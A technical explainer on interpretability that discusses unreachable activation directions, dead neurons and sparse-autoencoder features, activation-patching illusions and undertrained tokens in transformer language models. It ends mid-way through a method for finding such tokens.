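A direction is missing if no reachable vector has a component along it. If the reachable vectors cover every direction but not every combination of values, only a region is missing.

The small ReLU layer in the first section has both a missing direction and unreachable vectors. By the end of training, its third input is always zero on the training data, so the direction of $x_3$ is missing on that data. No direction is missing in the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the vector $(-1, -1)$ is unreachable. The second neuron has weights of −0.60 and −0.20 on these two inputs, and its weighted sum is positive only on unreachable vectors such as this one.

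The direction of a constant nonzero input counts as present because its weight acts as a bias. Checking only variances would wrongly discard this direction, since a constant has zero variance.

Strictly speaking, almost every activation vector in a language model is unreachable, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts up to a given length. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) apply this to activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. They prove that a steered activation almost surely equals no activation that a prompt produces. The result covers random steering vectors and the more common kind, the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. If someone chooses the vector so that the steered activation exactly matches another prompt's at one token, the match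 almost surely fails at the next.

The theorem concerns only exact equality, so it would apply even to an added vector of length $10^{-9}$, which would make no noticeable difference. It does not give the distance to the nearest natural activation. In tests on three open models, Mishra and colleagues found no prompt that reproduced the steered activations, and the remaining distances were well above zero, but they could not search all prompts. For interpreting weights, it is more useful to know how large the activation along a direction can get.

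### What the architecture rules out

Some limits follow from a network's design, so we can prove them without data. An attention head in GPT-2 Small computes 64 numbers, which its output matrix turns into a vector of length 768. The head's output therefore always lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, leaving at least 704 dimensions that it never reaches. If we multiply this head's output matrix by the weights of a later layer, the result depends only on how those weights act on that subspace.

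The feed-forward layers of the same model map 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden neurons and back. Before the nonlinearity, the hidden vectors span at most 769 dimensions, including one for the bias. The nonlinearity bends this flat set into a curved one that can extend along all 3,072 directions. The inputs to the output weights may therefore have no missing direction, even though the set still has at most 768 degrees of freedom.

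Normalization removes a direction more subtly. LayerNorm takes a vector $x$, subtracts the mean $m$ of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and applies a learned gain $g_i$ and bias $b_i$ to each coordinate:

$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-m}{s} + b_i .$$

For $x = (1, 2, 3, 6)$, the normalized values before the gain and bias are $(-1.07, -0.53, 0, 1.60)$. They sum to zero, as they do for every input, so the uniform direction $(1,1,1,1)$ is missing at that point. After the gain and bias, the constraint becomes

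$$\sum_i \frac{y_i}{g_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i}.$$

The output's component along the direction with coordinates $1/g_i$ is therefore constant. If that constant is zero, no input produces a component along this direction. Otherwise, weights along it act as a bias. The direction changes as the gains change during training, so weights along the final direction may have received gradients earlier.

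RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting the mean, so no direction is missing from its outputs. It turns the same vector into $(0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70)$. Both methods fix the vector's length before applying the gain, so the normalized vectors lie on a sphere.

LayerNorm also makes one direction irrelevant on the output side, because adding the same number to every coordinate of its input $x$ does not change the result. GPT-2 applies a LayerNorm to the residual stream before every layer and before the final output, so the uniform component of what a layer adds to the stream has no effect. The average of each feed-forward hidden neuron's outgoing weights therefore does not affect the model's output.

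Activation functions make some activations impossible. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than 0, and a GELU neuron never outputs less than about −0.17. A GELU neuron that sometimes outputs 3 can therefore add three times its output vector to the residual stream but can subtract at most about 0.17 times that vector. Gated feed-forward layers, as in Llama models, don't have this limit because they multiply the activation function's output by a second value that can be any positive or negative number.

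The first layer receives only a finite list of vectors. In a toy model with 100 tokens, a width of 128 and no position vectors, there are at least 28 directions that no input to this layer produces. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, which give about 51 million possible inputs to the first layer. We expect these inputs to span all 768 directions, but we can still list them and compute the layer's response to each one exactly.

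At the other end of the network, the softmax ignores a uniform shift of the logits, the scores that the model gives to the tokens:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The logits $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(102, 101, 100)$ both give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The part of the output matrix that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on the probabilities. In a model of width 768, this part has 768 free values, one for each input to the matrix. A neuron that raises a token's logit by 3 makes the token more likely only if it raises the other logits by less.

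### Why the residual stream fills up

In a network without residual connections, later layers can't recover information along a direction that an earlier layer discards. In a transformer, the residual stream after any layer is the sum of the embeddings and all the layer outputs so far. This sum has exactly zero component along a direction on every input only if each term does, or if the terms always cancel. Neither is likely, because there are tens of thousands of embeddings that start at random values and only hundreds or a few thousand dimensions.

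Makelov, Lange and Nanda found that for every direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8, at least one later attention head has a query matrix that doesn't map it to zero. The query matrices determine what each head attends to. The uniform direction still has no effect on the queries, because LayerNorm removes it before the query matrices act.

Directions deep in a transformer are thus usually weak, not empty, and we have to measure how weak.

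### The effective rank of activations

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this for attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. At each site they collected 10 million activation vectors, subtracted the mean and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the resulting matrix. To summarize the spectrum they used the effective rank:

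$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

If all the singular values are equal, the effective rank is the number of dimensions. For singular values of 10, 1 and 1 it is about 1.8, although the activations vary in three directions.

Their main experiments used the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096. The effective rank of the attention output was about 60% of the width, compared with around 90% for the feed-forward output and the residual stream. The other two measures also set attention outputs apart:

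| Measure | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Dimensions needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

For the second row, they projected the activations onto the strongest directions and ran the rest of the model on the result. Setting the activations to zero increases the loss, and they measured how much of that increase the projected activations avoided.

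The pattern mostly held in other models. This table gives each model's effective ranks as a share of its width, calculated from values in the paper's appendix.

| Model and text | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
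| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. The effective rank of the same model's residual stream was 77% on Chinese text and 49% on code. The active subspace therefore depends on both the model and the dataset, and an estimate from one kind of text may not hold for another.

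In standard attention, the heads' dimensions add up to the full width, so the number of heads doesn't explain the low values for attention. Wang and colleagues trace much of the shortfall to the output matrix. The variance of the attention output along a direction is the variance of the combined head outputs along a matching direction, multiplied by a factor that the output matrix determines. The head outputs shape the spectrum for the strongest directions, while the output matrix causes most of the decline for the weakest ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that different heads write to overlapping subspaces.

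The shapes of the matrices could produce part of this gap without any learning. If the combined head outputs varied equally in every direction and the output matrix were an untrained square Gaussian matrix, the effective rank would be about 80% of the width, because such a matrix has many singular values near zero. A random feed-forward output matrix, which has about four times as many inputs as outputs, would give more than 95%. Shape cannot explain the whole gap, because only about 1.3% of the random square matrix's singular values would fall below 1% of the largest, compared with 25.3% in Llama. An untrained checkpoint, such as Pythia's step 0, would be a better control.

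A low effective rank does not show that any direction is unreachable. Suppose that a direction has an activation of 50 on one token in a million and zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.05, or 1% of that of an ordinary direction with a standard deviation of 5. It would look negligible in the spectrum, even though its activation on that one token is ten times the ordinary direction's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues also excluded activation vectors with unusually large norms, more than five standard deviations from the mean. This kept outliers from dominating the estimate, but it may also have removed inputs that activate rare directions.

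### Dictionary features that never fire

Weak directions also matter for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break activations into interpretable parts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. Features that never activate are called dead.

Wang and colleagues found more dead features where the effective rank was lower. In dictionaries of 32,768 features with 64 active at a time, 55% of features were dead for the attention output of Llama's layer 15 and 8% for the residual stream. Far fewer features died when they projected the starting feature directions onto the strongest 768 activation directions. Projecting onto random subspaces instead made the results worse. In a dictionary of a million features, their method combined with a modified optimizer cut the dead share from 87% to below 1%.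 They say it is unresolved whether low rank causes dead features.

A direction can also fail to activate because the activations sit far from the origin. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, write a feature's input as

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu),$$

where $w$ is the feature's reading direction and $\mu$ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every input. If it is very negative, no input can push the sum above zero, and the feature never fires. They measure the offset by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. For randomly chosen directions and roughly Gaussian activations, the share that never rises above zero is

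$$\Phi(-C/\gamma).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. The formula gives about 0.001% for $\gamma=1$, 20% for $\gamma=5$ and 39% for $\gamma=15$. As the offset grows, the result approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean.

More features die in autoencoders that keep only the $k$ largest values, because the features best aligned with the mean are kept on every input. When 64 of 8,192 features are kept, a similar formula predicts that 98% die for $\gamma=15$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models, death rates tended to rise with $\gamma$, with rank correlations of 0.82 for features stuck below zero and 0.89 for those that never made the top $k$.

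Subtracting the mean before training tests this explanation. At initialization, this centering reduced the share of dead features from 83% to near zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. Without centering, the autoencoder has to learn the offset. In simulations with a large $\gamma$, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. In a few layers, mostly in protein and genomic models, some features stayed dead even after centering because most of the variance lay in a few directions. Rescaling all directions to equal variance left no dead features in these layers either.

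Both studies concern the dictionary, so a dead feature doesn't show that its direction is unreachable. In the offset case, the activations can vary in every direction and still lie entirely on one side of the origin. An analysis that subtracts the mean, as the effective-rank study does, cannot detect this missing region.

### Searching for an input that excites a direction

These results suggest the following procedure for deciding whether a direction $v$ is missing:

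1. List the directions and regions that the architecture rules out.
2. Collect activations on varied text, and compute both the covariance and the average of $xx^\top$ without subtracting the mean. A direction that is near zero in the covariance only is constant, not missing.
3. List the directions with the least variance, then measure them on text that played no part in choosing them. Record the largest value of $|v\cdot x|$ as well as the variance.
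4. Search for inputs that excite each direction. Try rare languages, code, random tokens and unusual symbols, then change the tokens of a prompt one at a time and keep the changes that increase $|v\cdot x|$.
5. Run the same search on a direction that a rare, known prompt excites, to see whether the search can find it.

For the fourth step, gradients with respect to the token embeddings can suggest which tokens to change. The sample must contain many more vectors than the layer has dimensions, since 1,000 vectors span at most 1,000 dimensions. Rounding adds a little noise to every direction, so an empty direction may not measure exactly zero.

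The table shows why variance alone is not enough. The numbers are invented, and the last column gives the largest activation the search found.

| Direction | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest in the sample | Largest after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rare | 0 | 0.05 | 50 | 60 |

A weight component of strength 1 would contribute at most 0.4 along the weak direction but 60 along the rare one. If the sample had missed the rare tokens, the rare direction would have looked unused, and only the search could have found inputs that produce activations along it.

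One input that produces a direction proves that the direction is reachable, but failing to find one within the compute budget doesn't prove that it is unreachable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, too many to check exhaustively, and optimization over tokens can get stuck. The control in step 5 makes a failed search more informative, but still doesn't make it a proof. The result also holds only for the current model, because fine-tuning the earlier layers changes the reachable set.

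We can sometimes prove an upper bound from the weights instead. An attention head averages its value vectors with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so its output along $v$ can't be larger than the largest contribution of any single token. Suppose the head's input passes through RMSNorm, and let $W_V$ include the learned gain. Each normalized input has length at most $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the model's width, so

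$$|v\cdot \text{output}| \le \sqrt d\,\lVert v^\top W_O W_V\rVert .$$

For a width of 768 and a norm of 0.001 on the right, no prompt can produce more than 0.028. Summing these bounds over many heads and layers soon makes them too loose to be useful, so they work best for single components and early layers.

### Patching can activate a dormant direction

Researchers often change activations directly to find out what a direction does, and this can produce states that no input would. In activation patching, one runs a model on input $B$ but replaces some activation with its value from input $A$. To patch a single direction $v$ of length 1, one changes only the component along it:

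$$x_B + \bigl(v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B\bigr)\,v .$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a path that the model doesn't normally use. They call a direction causally disconnected if it never affects the output, and dormant if it hardly varies on the inputs studied but would affect the output if it took other values. If a patched direction is a mixture of the two, the variation along the disconnected part sets the value of the dormant part.

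Their example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Here $h_1$ is disconnected from the output, $h_2$ is dormant because it is 0 for every input, and $h_3$ carries the signal. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, so the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The patch seems to have found the direction that carries the input, but no input produces $(3,2,1)$. They also proved that, when the dormant part is exactly constant on the data, an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions gives the largest effect.

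They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence that, for example, mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", and it has to supply the name that has appeared only once, Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about the position of the repeated name, and that the feed-forward layer in layer 8 contributes little. For both that feed-forward layer and the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used an optimization method to find the direction that best switched the position information when patched.

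The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent hidden directions have no effect on the layer's output. The table splits each direction into a part that affects the output of the next matrix or matrices and a part that doesn't. For the residual stream, the query matrices of three important later heads determine this split. The first column of numbers gives the average reduction in the logit gap between the two names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

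| What they patched | Reduction in logit gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, all hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward layer, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that affects the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, all values | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that those heads respond to | 127.5% | 63.1% |

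When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part or patched the whole layer, the effect mostly disappeared in the feed-forward layer but remained in the residual stream. They recommend patching the residual stream because every update at a token must pass through it, so a patch there can't activate a path that the model normally bypasses.

Their random control is the strongest evidence. They drew random weights for a feed-forward layer, scaled them so that its outputs were as large as those of layer 8, and trained a direction in its hidden values. To avoid damaging the model, they kept the real layer and added only the difference that the patch made to the random layer's output. This direction reduced the logit gap more than the one in the trained layer. A successful patch in a feed-forward layer therefore doesn't show that the layer learned anything about the task. Even with random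 weights, the hidden values still carry the information and the output matrix can move the residual stream in the right direction, which is all the patch needs.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so a direction that faithfully represents a concept may have a component along them. They call the reachable set, the activations that inputs can produce, the data-induced submanifold.

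Their main argument is a calculation on the copying network. The direction $(0,0,1)$ carries the signal, but only its component $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ affects the output. When they patched only this component from input 5 into input 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the correct direction.

This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and nothing is lost. The rescaled part of the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also gives 5. In a network with a single output, we therefore can't distinguish the two directions by removing the ignored part and rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, since rotating the hidden layer makes their misleading direction look like the one that carries the signal. They argue that real models differ because attention heads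 and feed-forward layers are meaningful units, which such a rotation would mix.

Wu and colleagues also state that these patches stay within the data-induced submanifold by construction. This is true when one replaces the whole activation with its value from a real input, but not when patching single directions, as the unreachable state $(3,2,1)$ shows.

Their criticisms of the experiments are more persuasive. The patch in the feed-forward layer flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the logit measure can exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit gap shrinks by about 50% but the prediction stays the same. The effect in GPT-2 was larger than this. The patch reduced the average logit gap of about 3.5 by 46.7%, which lowers the odds from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1. Makelov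 and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component when several contribute to the answer.

Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall in the larger GPT2-XL. The original paper trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction may fit only that pair, so the experiment is weak evidence about how facts are stored. When Wu and colleagues replicated the name task, they flipped 70% of predictions in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. These numbers are almost the same as the original paper's, so the two groups disagree mostly about how to interpret the results.

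*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits the dispute by comparing learned patches with patches of the whole activation at the same site. It found that even the validated direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than replacing the entire residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). It also explains that checking the size of a patch is not enough, because the change along a single direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations. A patch can therefore activate a dormant path while staying within the normal range of sizes.

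A dormant direction may still be reachable, because Makelov and colleagues measured dormancy only on sentences of one type. Other text might strongly activate the same direction in layer 8. The search procedure above could test this by looking for text on which the feed-forward layer's output reaches the value that the patch produced. If it found such text, the patch would have used a path that the model uses for something other than this task.

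## Neurons that never fire and tokens that training never showed

Weights that receive strong activations can also be idle if their neuron never turns on, and gradient descent then can't change them. Something similar happens to the embedding of a token that never appears in the training text.

### Why a dead ReLU neuron stops learning

A dead neuron is one whose output is zero on every input tested. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $u$. Its weighted sum, or pre-activation, is $z = w\cdot x + b$. Its output is $h = \max(0,z)$, and it adds $h\,u$ to the layer's output. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, then

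$$\nabla_w L = (g\cdot u)\,\mathbf 1[z>0]\,x, \qquad \nabla_b L = (g\cdot u)\,\mathbf 1[z>0], \qquad \nabla_u L = h\,g,$$

where $\mathbf 1[z>0]$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. When $z$ is negative, the first two gradients are zero because ReLU is flat there, so a small change in $w$ or $b$ doesn't change the output. The third is zero because $h$ is zero. A neuron that is off on every training input therefore gets no gradient on either side.

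Momentum keeps a neuron's weights moving briefly after the neuron dies. With Adam's usual setting, the running average of past gradients then shrinks by 10% per step, so the weights move by a total of up to about nine times the size of the last update. If that update made the neuron inactive, the extra movement pushes it further into the inactive range.

Without weight decay, a dead neuron's weights keep the values they had when it died. These are the random starting values if the neuron was never on, and partly learned values otherwise. If decay acts on every parameter, it multiplies $w$, $b$ and $u$ by the same survival factor $s$. The pre-activation keeps its sign, so the neuron stays off on the same inputs. If a new input turns it on, it contributes $s^2$ times what it would have contributed before the decay.

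Many recipes, including Pythia's, exempt biases from decay. The pre-activation then becomes $s\,w\cdot x + b$, and the sign of the bias determines whether decay can turn the neuron back on. Suppose $w\cdot x$ lies between −3 and −1 on the training inputs. With a bias of 0.5, $z$ starts between −2.5 and −0.5. Once decay has halved $w$, $z$ lies between −1 and 0, and any further decay turns the neuron back on for some inputs. With a bias of −0.5, decay moves $z$ towards −0.5 on every input. Eventually $w$ is so small that no input of normal size can turn the neuron on.

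### How neurons die and revive

Some neurons are off from the start. With zero biases and symmetric random weights, each neuron in a layer has a 50% chance of being off on a given nonzero input, so all $n$ neurons are off together with probability $2^{-n}$. In a plain chain of narrow layers, the chance that at least one layer is entirely off grows with depth. *Farkas layers* (2019) describes a result by Lu and colleagues that the probability of a network being "born dead" approaches one as its depth grows. In a wide transformer, the chance of a whole layer being off is negligible, and the residual stream would carry the signal past a dead layer anyway. Individual neurons can still start dead if the activations are far from the origin, for the same reason that dictionary features can.

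A single large update can also kill a neuron. One step of gradient descent on an input $x$ changes the pre-activation on that input by

$$-\eta\,(g\cdot u)\,(\lVert x\rVert^2 + 1).$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, $g\cdot u = 1$ and a squared input length of 100, the change in $z$ is −10.1. If the training inputs resemble one another and $z$ was between 0 and 5 on all of them, the neuron is now off on every one. The survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) lists high learning rates and large negative biases as causes of dead neurons. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) attributes them to the large jumps of adaptive optimizers and reports that dead neurons appear early and persist. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) found that units in a simplified model can die however their weights are initialized.

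A neuron can die with its learned weights intact if earlier layers drift until $w\cdot x$ is negative on every input. Earlier layers can also revive it, but only if they receive a gradient. In a chain with one neuron per layer, a dead neuron blocks the only path, so the layers before it stop learning too. In a wide network, the earlier layers keep learning through other neurons and the residual stream, and they may happen to move $w\cdot x$ above zero. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that ReLU neurons are often inactive at particular steps of training but rarely throughout. A revived neuron first writes along the same outgoing direction as before. Fine-tuning can revive a neuron just as pretraining can.

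Muon can leave some neurons barely updated even though they still fire, because it equalizes the singular values of the update but not the sizes of its rows, and each row belongs to one neuron. For three neurons with one input and a momentum of $(3, 4, 0.01)$, Muon divides by the length, about 5, and produces $(0.6, 0.8, 0.002)$. The third neuron barely moves, whereas Adam would give all three steps of similar size.

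Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, prove in general that if a row of a tall momentum matrix has length at most $\epsilon$, the matching row of Muon's update has length at most $\epsilon$ divided by the smallest singular value of the momentum. They suggest that the effect reinforces itself, because a neuron with small incoming updates passes little gradient to its outgoing weights. In their 340-million-parameter language models, Muon produced two groups of neurons, one of which received almost no update. Giving every row of the update the same length eliminated that group and lowered the validation loss.

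### Dead neurons in language models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons that never fire in the OPT models, a ReLU family with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, forum posts, legal and medical text, mathematics and code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired on any of this text.

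The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the other neurons also fired most rarely. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers assign separate neurons to simple patterns, such as particular tokens, and that larger models have more neurons than they need for this. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It applies normalization after each block instead of before, so the number of dead neurons depends on design as well as size.

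Activation functions such as GELU and SiLU are rarely exactly zero, so counting dead neurons in newer models requires a threshold. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) call a neuron dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data, sampled from five question-answering and classification datasets. For OPT, they required the activation to be exactly zero.

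| Model | Activation | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.4% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.5% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that SiLU explains the low counts in the last three rows. This may be partly because their threshold is stricter for SiLU. Leaving aside pre-activations near zero, a GELU neuron meets it when its pre-activation is below about −1.5, and a SiLU neuron when its pre-activation is below about −3.5. SiLU neurons also recover more easily because their slope is larger at very negative pre-activations. At −5, the slope's magnitude is about 0.027 for SiLU, compared with 0.000007 for GELU.

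The choice of threshold can greatly change how often a neuron counts as active. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that is active on 70.9% of tokens with a cutoff of 0.1 and on 11.3% with a cutoff of 1. Small values can also matter, because even a gate of −0.05 has an effect if the value it multiplies is large. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron whose negative SiLU values play an important role.

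Dewulf and colleagues therefore used a criterion based on both gradients and activations. They froze the weights of Rnj-1, a gated model with 8.3 billion parameters trained with Muon, and accumulated gradient momentum on four datasets. They called a neuron dead if the squared length of its row in Muon's update was below 1% of the average in both input matrices, and its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median. About 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. Almost all of these were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they were not specialists in one kind of text.

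In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model also trained with Muon, about 28.5% of the 8,192 first-layer neurons met the same criterion. Muon is unlikely to be the only cause, because OPT and Phi-2, which predate Muon, have similar shares in their first layers. Dewulf and colleagues call their survey of published models preliminary.

A layer can have sparse activations without any dead neurons. *BitSparse* (2026) found that 92.7% of the feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H 8B, which uses squared ReLU, were exactly zero. This could happen with every neuron firing on about 7% of tokens. A penalty on activations can cause both sparsity and dead neurons. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), the recommended penalty left an average of fewer than 30 of 5,632 neurons active per token, and over 30% of neurons never fired during a training step of a million tokens. The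 model's scores on standard tasks barely changed.

### From "dead on a sample" to "dead on every input"

If a neuron stays off on $N$ independent inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about $3/N$ of such inputs. For 20 million tokens, that is one in 6.7 million. OPT trained on 180 billion tokens, so a neuron firing at that rate could still have fired about 27,000 times during training. Neighboring tokens are also not independent, which weakens the guarantee, and the bound doesn't apply to other kinds of text. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare for their sample. The same problem arises in research on sparse autoencoders. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts dead features over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens because rare features can look dead in a single batch.

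To prove that a ReLU neuron is off on every input, we need an upper bound on its pre-activation that is not positive. The simplest is an interval bound, which uses only the lowest and highest possible value of each input:

$$z \le b + \sum_j \max(w_j\,l_j,\; w_j\,u_j), \qquad l_j \le x_j \le u_j .$$

Consider a neuron with $w = (0.3, -0.5, 0.2, -0.4)$ and $b = -1.45$. Its input comes from a LayerNorm with gains of 1 and biases of 0, so the input vector has length at most 2 and its coordinates sum to zero. The more of these facts we use, the tighter the bound:

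| Fact used | Largest possible $w\cdot x$ | Largest possible $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate is between −2 and 2 | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| The vector has length at most 2 | 1.47 | 0.02 |
| Length at most 2, and the coordinates sum to zero | 1.41 | −0.04 |

The second row is $2\lVert w\rVert$, which the vector pointing along $w$ reaches. For the third, we subtract the mean of $w$ from each weight, which gives $(0.4, -0.4, 0.3, -0.3)$, and multiply the length of that vector by 2. This third bound proves that no prompt can turn this neuron on, while the first two are correct but too loose to prove it.

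Such proofs are hard to get in a wide model. At a width of 4,096, normalized vectors have length 64, so a neuron whose incoming weights have length 1 would need a bias below about −64. If the neuron has no bias, as in Llama, the length bound can't prove that it is off, because the bound doesn't rule out inputs along $w$.

We can get a better bound for the first feed-forward layer. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines a ReLU neuron's dead set as the inputs on which the neuron is off, and points out that without a bias this set is a convex cone. Rescaling an input therefore doesn't turn the neuron on, so we can ignore RMSNorm's division and include only its gains in $w$. In a model without position vectors, the input to this layer is a token embedding plus the outputs of the first attention heads, and each head averages over a finite list of token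 vectors. Suppose every embedding contributes at most −0.9 to $w\cdot x$, and there are two heads, which contribute at most 0.4 and 0.3. Then $w\cdot x$ is at most −0.2 for every prompt.

In Phi-2 we don't need bounds, because the first feed-forward layer runs in parallel with attention and takes only the token embedding as input. We could run each of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries through it and find exactly which of the 21.5% of neurons that Singh and Sajjad flagged stay near zero on every input.

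If the bound is positive, we can use the token search from the previous section to look for an input that turns the neuron on. The search should maximize $z$, because the output $h$ has zero gradient while the neuron is off. It can start from the sampled inputs that came closest to activating the neuron. As with missing directions, a failed search doesn't prove that no such input exists.

### Tokens without gradients

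The inputs to check include tokens that never occurred in training. Most language models store two vectors per vocabulary entry. The input embedding $e_i$ represents token $i$ when it appears in a prompt. The output embedding $o_i$ determines the token's logit $o_i\cdot r$, where $r$ is the final activation vector.

The input embedding receives a gradient only at positions where the token occurs. If it never occurs, $e_i$ changes only through weight decay. The output embedding is different because the softmax compares all tokens at every position. Its gradient at one position is

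$$\nabla_{o_i} L = (p_i - y_i)\,r,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For an absent token $y_i$ is always 0, so each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of $p_i\,r$ and lowers the logit. The push weakens as $p_i$ falls. If $r$ and the other logits stayed fixed, the logit would fall by about

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \eta\lVert r\rVert^2 p_0\,t\right)$$

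in $t$ steps from a starting probability $p_0$. With $\eta\lVert r\rVert^2 = 77$ and $p_0 = 0.00002$, it would fall by 5 in 100,000 steps. Adam slows less, because it rescales small gradients.

Training pushes the output embeddings of all absent tokens in nearly the same way, so they drift in a common direction. Some models tie the two embeddings, so that $e_i$ and $o_i$ are the same vector. An absent token's input embedding then drifts too, and when that token appears in the input, the model receives a direction that training produced by making absent tokens less likely to be predicted.

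When input and output embeddings are separate, whether $e_i$ decays depends on the training code. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports that the first version of OLMo did not decay embeddings, so absent tokens kept their starting vectors. OLMo 1.7 decayed all embeddings, and those of absent tokens ended near zero. Pythia decayed only weights that the forward pass used, so the input embedding of a token that never occurred should still equal its random initial value.

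Normalization can undo moderate decay. If the entries of an unseen embedding start at about 0.02 and shrink to 22% of that, or 0.0044, RMSNorm with a stabilizing constant of $10^{-6}$ scales the vector back to about 98% of full length. The next layer then receives a random vector almost as large as any other. If the entries shrank to 0.003% of their initial size, the constant would dominate and the output would be nearly zero.

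### Finding undertrained tokens

Tokens like these exist because developers often build the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from different data than they use for training. Land and Bartolo traced several strange entries in StarCoder2's vocabulary to single files, including a list of Wordle solutions with Swiss German words. Their method for finding undertrained tokens has three steps:

1. Convert each token to text and back. Set aside tokens that ordinary text never produces, as well as fragments of characters.
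2. Rank the remaining tokens. With separate embeddings, a small input embedding is suspicious. With tied embeddings, they average the vectors of tokens known to be unused and look for vectors that point the same way.
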